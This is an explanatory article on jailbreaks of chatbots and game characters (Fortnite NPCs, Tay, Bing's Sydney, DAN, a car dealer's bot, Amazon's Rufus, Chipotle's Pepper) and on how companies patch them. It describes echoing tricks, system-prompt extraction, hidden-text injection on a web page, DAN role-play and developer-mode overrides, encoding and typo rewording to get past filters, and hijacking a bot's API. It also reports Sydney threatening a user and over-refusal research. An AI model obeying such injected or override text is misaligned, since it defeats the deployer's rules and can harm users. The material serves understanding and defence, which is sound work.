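# Jailbreaks of AI characters and chatbots in consumer products, and how companies patch them

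## How a generative character is built, and where it can fail

A generative character is a named persona in a consumer product whose lines are written on the spot by a language model rather than taken from a script, as in older products. Video games, talking toys, companion apps and shops' chat windows all use them. Nobody can check the lines in advance, so the company sets rules for what the character may and may not talk about. It then adds guardrails, a general term for measures that keep replies within those rules.

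Almost immediately, users ask for things the rules forbid. Some want to hear a famous villain swear, some want free rewards or computer code, and some don't know the rule exists. A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce something its maker or deployer has forbidden. When a jailbreak spreads, the company usually ships a hotfix (a quick change to the live product), and users then look for a workaround (a new way to get the same forbidden result).

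Two companies typically produce a character. The model provider makes the language model and sells access to it, and the deployer builds it into a public product. Which company can fix a failure depends on where in the system the failure occurred.

### From the microphone to the voice

Epic Games, which makes the online game Fortnite, documents its characters in unusual detail. In April 2026 it gave outside creators, who build their own game worlds ("islands") inside Fortnite, an experimental tool for adding characters that hold spoken conversations. Epic's *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026) describes a gatekeeper, one of the game's non-player characters (NPCs). To enter a tournament, a player might have to reach a certain level and then convince the gatekeeper that they are worthy, at which point the city gates open. A player might tell the gatekeeper that they have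 reached the level whether or not they have.

Many products first use a separate speech recognition program to turn the player's speech into a transcript for the language model. If the transcript is wrong, every later part of the system works from the wrong words. In Epic's April design, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite processed the audio itself and generated the text of the reply.

The product's software puts a system prompt before the player's message. This hidden text sets the character's identity, what it may discuss and what it must refuse. In Fortnite, the creator writes much of this prompt. Epic Games' *Developing Personas Overview in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* explains that a creator supplies a personality, catchphrases, limits such as a ten-word cap on replies, and as many facts as they like. The creator's code can also add or remove prompts during a game, for instance to update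 the gatekeeper on the player's level. The software sends the conversation history too, because a language model keeps no memory between replies. Epic clears that history after each round.

The model generates a reply from all this text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A separate output filter can then block or replace the reply. Epic Games refers to "safety layers and filters" and gives one example in *LLM Conversations in Unreal Editor for Fortnite*: if a player expresses thoughts of self-harm, the character directs them to professional help. Software from the speech company ElevenLabs then turns the reply into the character's voice.

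A creator can have the model return a fixed value alongside its words, such as a mission status, and let the game's code act on it, for example by opening a gate. A player who tricks the character may therefore get an undeserved reward as well as an embarrassing line.

| Part | What it does | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Turns sound into text | A supplier builds it, the deployer chooses it |
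| System prompt | Sets persona and rules | Deployer |
| Conversation history | Carries earlier turns forward | Deployer |
| Language model | Generates the reply | Model provider |
| Output filter | Blocks or replaces a reply | Deployer, sometimes the provider too |
| Synthetic voice | Speaks the reply | A supplier builds it, the deployer chooses it |

This division is more complicated in Fortnite, where Epic lets thousands of outside creators write the prompt. Epic Games (2026) tells them in its developer rules that "your island is your responsibility". It forbids them from building romantic partners or mental health advisers, and threatens account bans for designing a persona to get past its filters. It has also locked 17 of its own well-known characters so that creators cannot edit them. The April announcement named Google's model, but Epic's undated documentation describes language models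 that Epic hosts itself. A deployer that hosts its own models can change them without waiting for a supplier to act.

### Why a rule in the prompt is weaker than a rule in code

A creator could write the gatekeeper's level requirement in code, as a check that compares the player's level with a number, and then nothing the player says has any effect on it. Or the creator could write it in the system prompt, as an English sentence telling the character to turn away anyone below that level. The sentence will probably work most of the time, but the model receives it in the same stream of text as the player's claim to have qualified.

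In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, the Centre's technical director David C compares prompt injection with a similar-looking attack on databases. Attackers typed commands into a form field meant for a name, and the database ran them. Programmers fixed this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database could not mistake one for the other. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. David C thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed. He advises developers to assume that someone will eventually fool the model, and to use safeguards in ordinary code to limit what the whole system can do.

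Model providers have tried to train the missing separation in. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" that covers instructions from OpenAI, from developers and from users. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a paper from OpenAI, give the idea an exact form. They rank the sources of text as system, developer, user, tool. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the replies that the source at rank i would accept. Going down the ranks:

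Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that overlap contains at least one reply; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

If the system prompt forbids opening the gate and the player demands that it open, no reply can satisfy both, so the system prompt takes priority. If the player only asks for an answer in rhyme, the gatekeeper can refuse in rhyme. A program that computed which replies each instruction allows would never let the player through. A language model doesn't compute this, and training only makes replies that fit the pattern more likely, so the player can still get through.

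How often models obey the system prompt over a conflicting user message has changed a good deal. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2024 by putting one formatting rule in the system prompt and a contradictory one in the user's message, such as at least ten sentences against fewer than five. The models followed single rules 75 to 91% of the time, but when the rules clashed they obeyed the system prompt alone in only 10 to 46% of cases on average. OpenAI's newer GPT-5-Mini scored 84% on one of the company's own tests of such conflicts before any extra training, though the tests differ too much for the gap to measure progress. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) still calls the boundary between system and user instructions brittle, but the evaluations it cites date from 2024 and 2025 and include *Control Illusion*. A broader review,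 *Prompt Governance?* (2026), reports that models resolve conflicts between instructions with only moderate accuracy and behave less stably as developers add more rules.

Characters pose an extra difficulty because the prompt asks the model both to stay in character and to refuse certain things, and a refusal can break the character. In *RoleFUZZER*, Ghate, Saxon and colleagues (2026) gave three models the role of a game villain who had to remain menacing, stay in role and respect a player's safety signals (signs that the player has had enough). Another model simulated the players. Two open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma4-31B, overrode the safety signals in 58% and 62% of conversations, while Claude Haiku 4.5 had the opposite problem and broke character in 73%. The simulated players were meant to provoke failures, so these figures don't measure how often they happen in a live game. Ghate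 and colleagues attribute the opposite failures under the same instructions to defaults each model acquired in training. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) reports that safety training also suppresses a model's ability to portray convincing villains.

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the murderous computer HAL 9000. At the start of a conversation, models with a persona complied with more harmful requests than the same models without one, but they also refused more harmless requests.

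### Four failures that people confuse

News reports tend to call every embarrassing chatbot a jailbreak, which hides what went wrong.

The term "jailbreak" refers to the forbidden result, while "prompt injection" refers to a method, in which the model treats input text as an instruction that overrides the deployer's. The two overlap when a user talks a character out of its hidden rules to get a forbidden reply, but each can also occur alone. A user may extract something forbidden with a sad story that contains no instruction, and a third party may inject instructions through a document the user didn't write. Willison (2024), the programmer who named prompt injection, distinguishes the two by target instead. In his definitions, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into the model, and prompt injection attacks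 an application that combines a developer's trusted text with a stranger's untrusted text. By these definitions, much of what people do to game characters would count as prompt injection.

A capability leak happens when a narrow product bot does general work that its deployer never meant to offer. In April 2026, Fast Company attributed such leaks to prompt injection that strips away the bot's corporate persona and exposes the general model underneath. A leak may also happen simply because the deployer never thought to forbid programming questions, so the bot answers them. Even if the bot produces nothing harmful, the deployer pays for the computing.

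Some failures happen without any user provoking them, so banning troublemakers doesn't prevent them. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer about a discount procedure that did not exist, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) found that models often miss instructions in their system prompts even when no user instruction conflicts with them.

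### The kinds of exploit

Most of what users do to characters falls under five headings:

- Echoing: the user gets the character to repeat words that the user supplied, so that a banned word comes out in the character's voice.
- Fiction: the user presents a forbidden request as part of a story, a joke or a game.
- False facts: the user claims a status or an achievement that they don't have, such as being an administrator or having finished a quest.
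- Leading it off its task: the user moves from the product's subject to something unrelated, often by small steps.
- Wearing it down: the user repeats a request, or approaches it through many harmless-looking turns.

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) sorts 1,364 hostile conversations between 48 students and a small Italian-language model into seven families of jailbreak techniques. Students often used several techniques in one conversation.

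The length of a conversation alone doesn't predict whether a model's safeguards will weaken. In experiments by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, which ran past 100 rounds without hostile pressure, models playing a persona became more likely to refuse harmful requests as the persona faded and their ordinary behaviour returned. This helps when the ordinary behaviour is safe, but presumably hurts when a rule exists only in the prompt, such as an instruction to discuss only the menu. In AI toys, by contrast, safeguards have weakened over long conversations.

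### The repairs, from quickest to slowest

1. Block a word. The block sits in code, so no argument gets round it, and it reliably stops that exact string. It does not stop a misspelling or a paraphrase. David C warns against relying on lists of known bad phrases because an attacker can reword them in infinitely many ways. A block also catches innocent uses of the word.

2. Edit the system prompt. This can close a gap that the deployer forgot, such as the missing rule about programming. It is much less good at teaching judgement. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models under eight families of system prompt. They separated two quantities, using H for the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses, F for the share of safe requests that it wrongly refuses, and z for the function that converts a share into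 standard deviations:

   d′ = z(H) − z(F), how well the model tells unsafe from safe

   c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], how reluctant it is to refuse anything

Changing the prompt moved c far more than d′. Prompts that stressed refusing gave an average c of 0.30, against 0.55 for prompts that stressed answering, and all 13 models shifted the same way. If d′ stays at 2.4, moving from the answering prompts to the refusing ones raises correct refusals from about 74% to 82% and wrongful ones from about 4% to 7%. A stricter prompt therefore adds some safety but also some over-blocking, the refusal of harmless conversation. The exact numbers may not carry over to a game character, because the prompts were general safety instructions with no persona and the three most advanced models answered only 28 to 30 requests each.

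3. Add a filter. A filter takes no part in the conversation, so the user can't charm it, and a trained one can catch meanings as well as spellings. Products may stack several, as Epic did with three layers around its Darth Vader. Filters do worst where no single line looks bad. Giarrusso and colleagues point out that many deployed filters look for harmful content, which may appear only at the end of a long approach, and so miss the steps that led there.

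4. Shorten conversations. A reset throws away whatever pressure the user has built up, along with everything the character has learned about them. It can't stop an exploit that works straight away. In the RoleFUZZER tests the first violation came, on average, between the second and fifth turn, though those conversations lasted only eight turns.

5. Change or retrain the model. This is the one repair that can improve the model's own judgement. A deployer that rents its model can switch to another, but usually has to leave deeper retraining to the provider. In the OpenAI experiment, retraining raised resistance to adaptive human attackers from 63.8% to 88.2%, which still leaves roughly one failure in eight, and a score for user preference fell slightly. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) proposes training a safe role into the model itself, on the grounds that merely prompting a well-behaved persona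 has given limited protection. Any new model may also change how a familiar character talks.

6. Limit who may use it. Epic, for example, lets parents decide whether a child may talk to AI characters. Such limits reduce the harm of a bad reply by keeping it from the people it would hurt most. They leave the character exactly as easy to fool as before, and they depend on knowing who is at the keyboard.

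7. Withdraw it. Nobody can jailbreak a character that the company has switched off. Withdrawal does nothing about the recordings already in circulation, and it takes the character away from everyone who was using it as intended.

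## Tay, Bing's Sydney and ChatGPT's DAN: the first rounds of patch and workaround

Companies had tried most of these repairs by the end of 2023, on chatbots that are now obsolete. Microsoft withdrew Tay in 2016 and has since replaced the model behind Sydney. Researchers tested DAN on 2023 versions of ChatGPT, so the success rates they measured are no guide to how a 2026 model behaves. The cases are still useful because users and researchers documented them closely, in Tay's case almost to the minute.

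### Tay and the repeat command

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot with the manner of a 19-year-old American woman, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Anyone could tweet at it and get a public reply. Tay came before the large language models used in today's characters, but it had a simple safeguard of canned answers on some sensitive subjects, such as the killing of Eric Garner by New York police in 2014.

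Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed the day's events on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). Users of 4chan's politics board opened a thread about Tay at 11:00 and spent hours trying to provoke it, more or less at random. They got some laughs but did little damage. At about 16:50, a Twitter user discovered by accident that Tay would repeat a sentence if told to "repeat after me". Five minutes later, someone posted instructions on the board, with proof that the trick worked.

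After that, users could dictate whatever they liked and Tay would publish it. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes how they also misused a picture game in which Tay would circle a face in a photograph and add a comment. People sent it photographs of Hitler. All this was echoing, the same exploit Fortnite players used on Darth Vader nine years later.

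Not all of Tay's offensive replies were dictated. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied that it was made up. Thomas thought the repeat function was a scripted rule left over from ALICE, an open-source library for building chatbots, and that Microsoft's testers should have caught it. *Repeat After Me*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, gives the same explanation. The more popular story is that users taught Tay to be racist by talking to it. Some of Tay's most-shared replies also duplicated messages from weeks before the launch, so part of the problem probably lay in the training data. The cause matters for the repair, because a programmer can delete a leftover rule, but bad training data means rebuilding the bot.

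In eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, a Microsoft spokesperson blamed some users for "a coordinated effort" to abuse Tay's commenting skills. That explanation fits the evening better than the morning, since Thomas found no sign of a plan before the instructions were posted. Microsoft deleted the worst tweets and then took Tay offline about 16 hours after launch, by which time it had tweeted more than 96,000 times. Two days after launch, the company's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised in a blog post, as Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. Lee wrote that Tay would return only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious users.

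Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online five days later while testing it, and the bot tweeted rapidly until the company made the account private, according to Fortune (2016). Microsoft released a different chatbot, Zo, that December.

### Sydney, the name in the hidden instructions

Bing Chat was much closer to a modern generative character than Tay. Microsoft opened it to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023, using an OpenAI language model and Microsoft's own system prompt. A day later, Stanford student Kevin Liu used prompt injection to make the chatbot print the system prompt, which said that it was the chat mode of Bing search and must not disclose its internal alias, Sydney. Marvin von Hagen got the same result on 9 February, and Microsoft soon confirmed that the instructions were genuine.

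The leak embarrassed Microsoft, but the long conversations alarmed people more. *Bing Unbound*, a roundup from the time, includes a chat in which a New York Times reporter discussed psychology with the bot and asked about its inner desires. It replied that it loved him, and that he and his wife didn't love each other. When a reporter at The Verge asked for gossip about Microsoft, the chatbot claimed to have controlled its developers' webcams. Von Hagen asked what it thought of him, and it searched the web, found his tweet about the leaked instructions, and replied with threats.

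These users were curious and some were certainly pushing the chatbot, but none needed a special prompt to get those replies. *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft's post about the first week, offered two explanations: the model could lose track of which question it was answering in sessions of 15 or more questions, and it could take on the tone of the user's messages. Both are plausible because the conversation history includes the model's own replies, so one strange answer makes the next more likely.

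### What a turn cap fixes and what it costs

On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, a turn being one question and one reply. After the fifth turn the user had to start a new topic, and the software cleared the conversation. Microsoft said in its announcement, also titled *The new Bing & Edge*, that this was to keep the model from getting confused.

The cap directly addressed the cause Microsoft had named by ending chats at turn five, before they could reach turn 15. Like any reset, it did not stop attacks that work immediately, and it cleared only the conversation. The material that set off the threats against von Hagen was on the public web, where the chatbot could find it again in a new session.

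The five-turn cap affected everyone who wanted a longer chat. Microsoft played this down, saying that the "vast majority" of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. But 50 messages make about 25 turns, so the 1% figure leaves out conversations of six to 24 turns, which the cap also cut short.

Users complained at once. In a follow-up post, Microsoft acknowledged that many wanted longer chats back and said it had introduced the cap in response to "a handful of cases" that internal testing would not typically find. Ordinary testers might have found them, though, since a user had posted on Microsoft's own support forum what appeared to be a hostile exchange with Sydney in November 2022, months before the launch.

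Microsoft loosened the cap gradually. Four days after imposing it, the company allowed six turns per session and 60 per day, My TechDecisions reported. It then raised the session limit to eight turns, according to gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns*, and eventually to 30. By then Microsoft had also rewritten the system prompt so that the chatbot would end a conversation when it disagreed with the user and refuse to discuss its own existence or sentience. Because Microsoft made several changes so close together, nobody outside the company can tell how much the cap achieved. Some users called the result useless, and others said Microsoft had "lobotomized" Sydney.

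Cristiano Giardina got around Microsoft's restrictions with a website called Bring Sydney Back, which contained instructions in text that Bing's chatbot could read but human visitors could not see. When the chatbot read the page, these instructions overrode Microsoft's and the old persona returned. Limiting the number of turns in a conversation could not have prevented this, because the instructions came from the page.

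In February 2024, users again got Sydney-like threats out of Bing's chatbot, which Microsoft had by then renamed Copilot. Microsoft said the users had deliberately bypassed its safety filters. It did not remove the mode that still gave people access to the original model until August 2024. That model had acquired Sydney's name and manner during training, so Microsoft's new instructions could suppress the persona but not remove it.

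### DAN, a character written by the users

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. From December, users pasted in a description of a character called DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", and asked ChatGPT to answer as DAN would. They invented this persona because ChatGPT had no hidden one to draw out. The early prompts mostly repeated that DAN had no rules, and a common variant added a game in which DAN lost points for refusing. All of them exploited a conflict between two behaviours ChatGPT had learned, refusing certain requests and staying in a role when asked.

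The best record of what happened next is *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in open datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks. The researchers grouped the jailbreaks by similar wording into 131 families, which they called "communities". About nine in ten families contained fewer than nine prompts.

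The basic DAN family first appears in the data on 8 January 2023. A more elaborate family followed a month later, in which users told ChatGPT to disregard its earlier instructions or claimed that it was running in a special developer mode. These prompts averaged 934 tokens, compared with 426 for basic DAN. In other families, users asked for both an ordinary answer and one from a character who always took the opposite side, or set the whole request in a fictional world.

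Jailbreak prompts in general grew longer over the year, with peaks in June, September and November, when OpenAI released new versions of ChatGPT. Users seem to have responded to each update by writing longer prompts. In the tests, longer prompts were only slightly more successful, and the difference could easily have been chance. Basic DAN stopped spreading in October 2023, which Shen and colleagues tentatively attribute to continued patching.

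They also tested the prompts on three dated versions of GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT. The test used 30 questions in each of 13 areas that OpenAI's rules restricted. The researchers asked each question five times with each of 55 jailbreak prompts, five from each of the 11 largest families, for a total of 107,250 requests. An attempt counted as a success if the model answered the question.

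| Version of GPT-3.5 | Answered with no jailbreak | Answered with a jailbreak, average | Answered with the most effective jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| 13 June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| 6 November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The first column is high because the restricted areas included legal opinions, financial advice and political lobbying, where the model often answered anyway. The effect of a jailbreak is clearer in a single area. In March the model answered 5% of plain questions about illegal activity, and 52% when a jailbreak came first.

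The June update had almost no effect. The November update had such a large effect that the model became less likely to answer a question that came with a jailbreak than the same question on its own. When researchers pasted in one of the blocked prompts and asked for the sum of one and one, the model refused. OpenAI had not announced any such safeguard, but the new version seems to have reacted mainly to the wording of the jailbreak rather than to the question that came with it.

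Changing a prompt's wording partly got past the patch. Random typos in 10% of the words raised the success rate of the most effective prompt from 47.7% to 85.7%. For the average prompt, no kind of rewording raised the rate above 39%, compared with 68.5% in March. The patch therefore helped against someone who copied an old prompt from Reddit and gave up when it failed, but someone who kept trying usually needed fewer than ten rewordings to beat the prompt's original score. Three prompts from the smaller families still worked more than 80% of the time with no rewording.

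In the study, five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the text of the earliest one had stayed online for over 240 days. The success rates come from tests on the March versions of the models, so they don't show that the prompt worked on the live product for all eight months.

Most of the jailbreaks were close in meaning to ordinary prompts that asked ChatGPT to play a character in a game or story. This is a problem for makers of game characters, because a filter that looks for jailbreaks by meaning will have trouble catching them without also blocking innocent role-play. The invented characters could also make the model refuse requests it would otherwise fulfill. With one prompt, apparently written for sexual role-play, the model refused to write campaign emails because such work did not suit the character, though it wrote them without the prompt.

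### Who shares the prompts, and why

Most people who shared jailbreaks were amateurs. Shen and colleagues counted 803 accounts that had posted at least one, and 79% of them had posted only one. But 28 accounts curated jailbreaks for more than 100 days each, and the busiest shared 36 over 250 days.

Until August 2023 most jailbreaks appeared on Reddit and Discord, but from September websites for sharing prompts, such as FlowGPT, supplied more than three quarters. Some users there offered a jailbreak and a model together as a ready-made service, so newcomers no longer had to paste in a prompt. On Discord, some people asked others not to repost their prompts in public, to keep them from being noticed. One family of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, so a company watching only public forums would have seen it months late.

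Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 of the most visible jailbreakers for *Summon a Demon and Bind It* to find out why people jailbreak chatbots. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, as DAN was spreading. The interviewees' jobs ranged from research scientist to managing inventory at a weed farm. Most jailbroke models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one of them said. Some played set games, such as getting a model to suggest cannibalism, and one challenged friends and family to join in. Another, who had done improvised comedy, enjoyed posting the results and playing with the people who responded.

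Many jailbreakers also worried about what would happen if companies believed their models were under control, and wanted to show that the models weren't. A few did this for a living or hoped to be hired to, and many liked the attention a good screenshot brought.

Several interviewees doubted that rude output matters much by itself. One argued that nobody is harmed when a private chatbot says something offensive to the person who worked to make it do so, and that harm begins when the output reaches others. By that test, Tay was a worse failure than most DAN conversations because it posted its replies publicly. The same interviewee described a website that generated illustrated stories for children. An acquaintance who had learned how prompt injection worked tried it on the site, which then displayed pictures of beheadings.

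The interviewees expected their prompts to stop working eventually. Most spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack, and they saw companies block methods from week to week during the interview period. Even so, a professional tester could not think of any model that had not been broken. When one trick stopped working, the interviewees tried another kind. Inie and colleagues sorted their methods into 12 strategies and 35 techniques, with role-play only one of the strategies.

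The sample leans towards well-meaning people. The researchers looked for people who shared their jailbreaks openly, and they acknowledge that nobody was likely to confess a crime to them. All the interviewees were also unusually practised. In the study *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), 92 people tried to write jailbreaks, and participants with no special training in computing or language models also succeeded, though those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking higher tended to succeed more often.

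## Shop and service chatbots: a one-dollar car, free coding help and two doubtful stories

From 2023, shops, car dealers and parcel firms put the same kind of model as ChatGPT behind their chat windows. ChatGPT was meant to write code and tell stories, but nearly everything the model could do was outside the job of these companies' bots. Users could now make a bot look foolish without getting anything shocking out of it, for example by having a car dealer's assistant write computer programs. Some people also hoped to avoid paying for an AI subscription.

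### The dealership in Watsonville

In December 2023 Chris White, a musician and software engineer, was looking at cars on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a dealership in California, when he noticed that its chat window ran on ChatGPT. Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) reports that he wondered how general the bot was and asked it for a Python script, which it wrote. White had used no trick, so this was a simple capability leak. He posted screenshots on Mastodon, someone copied them to X, and strangers began trying to make the bot do sillier things. Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots* reports that it even suggested a Ford.

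Two users tried to get lower prices from the bot. Colin Fraser pretended to be a manager at the dealership and told the bot what deal to offer. The Decoder reports that he got it to cut the price of a 2020 Chevrolet Trax from $18,633 to $17,300 and include a weekend at a luxury resort.

Chris Bakke used a blunter method. According to Upworthy, he told the bot to agree with anything the customer said and to call every reply a legally binding offer. Then he said he needed a 2024 Chevy Tahoe, which sells for over $76,000, and had one dollar to spend. The bot accepted and called the offer legally binding, partly echoing Bakke's own words, much as Tay had echoed its users.

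The dealership didn't honour the deal. Fullpath, the software company that supplied the bot, switched it off on that dealer's site. Its chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, estimated that several hundred dealers were using its chatbots. He also said that users had spent hours trying to trick the bot and had failed far more often than they succeeded. Business Insider read some of the logs and confirmed that the bot often refused and kept returning to the subject of cars. Nobody published a count, but Horwitz's point is fair, because people post the screenshot that worked and not the attempts before it. Still, one success was enough to bring a crowd to the dealer's site.

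Motor1's reporters later tried the one-dollar trick on Ford dealers' chatbots and failed. The Watsonville chat has since returned, and Upworthy's impression is that it may no longer negotiate with customers. If a rule against negotiating exists only in the system prompt, a customer may still be able to get around it.

A month after the Watsonville incident, Ashley Beauchamp, a customer of the parcel firm DPD who couldn't easily get through to a human, asked the company's chatbot to swear and to write a poem about how bad DPD was. It did both. CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) notes that DPD quickly changed the bot and blamed a faulty system update. If that explanation is right, a routine update had removed a working guardrail, and a customer was the first to notice.

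CX Foundation also describes a failure that users did not cause. In February 2026, Olive, the assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, started telling customers about its mother. Woolworths said the likely cause was an attempt by staff to make Olive more personable, and removed that part of the script.

### Amazon's Rufus

Rufus, the shopping assistant that Amazon launched in its app and on its website in 2024, was a much more valuable target. Amazon says Rufus uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, Amazon's own Nova and a custom model built around its product catalogue, so a user who got past the shopping persona could reach a model that other people pay for.

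People found flaws in Amazon's Rufus well before the stories of 2026. Lasso Security, following up a tweet by a user named Jay Phelps, found that Rufus would answer almost any question, and concluded that Amazon had in essence given everyone free access to its model. 0Din, a programme founded by Mozilla, pays people for finding flaws in AI models. In February 2025 its *Amazon Rufus Guardrail Jailbreak via ASCII Integer Encoding* (2025) reported a more serious problem, which was that Rufus's filters missed forbidden requests written in a numeric code. 0Din's *Ødin Secures the Future of AI Shopping* credits Amazon with a rapid fix.

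That fix closed one route, but in late 2025 Reddit users described others. They worked out that Rufus ran on Claude. They also said that Amazon was blocking general questions with a simple keyword filter, and that they could get around it by out-arguing the bot or just telling it to stop refusing. Amazon's own list of models confirms that Rufus uses Claude, but the claim about the filter comes only from the Reddit users, as reported by Fast Company.

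In one test, Rufus refused to help a customer find a basic item of clothing, then produced a detailed list of places to get dangerous chemicals. In another, it drafted ways for minors to buy alcohol illegally. A keyword filter could produce this mix of refusals and harmful answers, but so could an erratic model. A clearer case of over-blocking came in 2025, when Virgin Money's chatbot treated the word "virgin" as offensive, though the customer was presumably naming the bank.

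It is unclear whether Amazon has closed the gap. On 6 March 2026 an X user posted a screenshot of Rufus answering a robotics question and recommended Rufus as a way to use Claude for free. In *Amazon's Rufus AI shopping assistant can be easily jailbroken*, Tom's Hardware checked the formula in the reply and found it correct.

On 24 March CX Foundation wrote that Amazon still hadn't tightened the bot's restrictions, and gave a new example of Rufus straying from its purpose, supplied by the analyst Ian Jacobs of Opus Research. On 9 April CIO's *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026) reported that CIO staff had reproduced the misuse. In the examples circulating by then, the bot wrote a short program for the Fibonacci sequence or gave a full recipe for spaghetti bolognese. The recipe shows that misuse can be hard to define, because Amazon sells groceries and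 someone who asks how to make bolognese may well be about to order mince.

On 13 May 2026 Amazon renamed the assistant Alexa for Shopping. Customers previously had to click an icon to reach Rufus, but Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026) reports that the replacement appears by default in the search bar. All the tests above predate the change, so they show that the gap was still open in April but not whether the new product has it.

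### What free answers cost, and what it costs to stop them

Nik Kale, a member of the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, told CIO that a question about an order uses perhaps 200 to 300 tokens, while a request for code can easily use more than 2,000. He puts the difference at roughly ten to one. If a share p of sessions comes from freeloaders and each costs ten times as much as an ordinary session, then:

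freeloaders' share of the bill = 10p / (10p + 1 − p)

With p at 5%, freeloaders account for about 34% of the bill, and the bill is 45% larger than if everyone had asked about their orders. Another analyst, Sanchit Vir Gogia, similarly estimates that 5 to 8% of traffic could use up a quarter or more of the spending. But the 5% is an assumption, and neither analyst cites a company that measured its freeloaders. Fast Company writes that Rufus's users were running up hefty costs and cites Lasso Security, but Lasso only warned in its post that this kind of misuse can do so.

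Other people CIO interviewed doubted that it matters. Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner said that most large organisations either pay a flat rate for their models or run them in-house. Justin St-Maurice of Info-Tech Research Group asked why anyone would bother when ChatGPT has a free version. Kale answered that free versions quickly hit limits, and that many company bots have none. *This problem might not need a solution* (2026), a reply to the CIO article, suggested that the best response may be to ignore the freeloaders and keep serving customers.

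That option is more reasonable than it sounds, because every fix also affects paying customers. A rule that limits the bot to business questions will block some legitimate ones. A cap on answer length stops someone from getting a whole program at once, but they can still ask for it in pieces, and a customer with a complicated problem gets an incomplete answer. A second model that checks each question adds cost and possibly a delay. Kate Leggett of Forrester, another research firm, would replace the large model with a small one that covers only the company's subject. A model that never learned to program can't give coding help, but she says this is also the most expensive approach.

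Kale prefers to monitor sessions and flag those that don't look like customer support. Jacobs advises deployers to enforce the bot's scope in the product, not only in the prompt. Both assume the model will sometimes try to help with any request.

### Pepper and Grimace

In March 2026 another image spread, showing Pepper, the chatbot of the American burrito chain Chipotle, solving a programming problem. CX Foundation reported the episode as fact and said Chipotle had already fixed the chatbot. Its example came from a LinkedIn post by Nishant Hooda, whose company, Docket, is named in the same article as one of the firms that help businesses test such bots.

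Chipotle then denied the story. Its spokesperson Sally Evans told CIO that the viral post was "Photoshopped" and that Pepper didn't use generative AI and couldn't write code. She didn't answer CIO's questions about what Pepper used instead and why Chipotle thought the image was fake. The person who seemed to have posted it first didn't answer CIO either.

Older descriptions of Pepper are consistent with Chipotle's denial but don't prove it. Fortune's *How Chipotle uses the cloud* (2025) describes the bot as one of the ways the chain uses AI, and TechTarget had earlier described it as using natural language processing. Both descriptions also fit older software that recognises what a customer is asking and picks a prepared answer.

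The events of June are much harder to reconcile with it. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reports that a developer named Maksim Soltan worked out how Pepper's chat window communicated with its server, so that other programs could send it questions directly. Rob Dezendorf, a technologist in Brooklyn, then built this connection into OpenCode, a free coding tool, added Chipotle's colours and published the result as ChipotlAI Max. *ChipotlAI-Max* (Downes, 2026) quotes the project's page, which claimed that Pepper ran on IPsoft's Amelia system and was still live. According to Gizmodo, Chipotle quickly changed its product to cut off this access.

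Gizmodo reports as fact that Pepper could code, but it describes no test of its own and relies on Dezendorf, who told it that the project had started as a joke. The project's 824 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub show only that people liked it. Chipotle's change is also weak evidence, because a company would want to block strangers' programs from its server whether or not its bot could code.

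Pepper existed, and in June two developers published software that they said used it to write code. Chipotle had flatly denied two months earlier that Pepper could do this. The March image may be fake even if the June project worked, and Chipotle may have changed Pepper in between. The project suggests that Pepper could write code at some point, because other developers could inspect the software and try it, which nobody can do with a screenshot. But no one has published an independent test like CIO's test of Amazon's bot, and no one can run one now that the access is closed.

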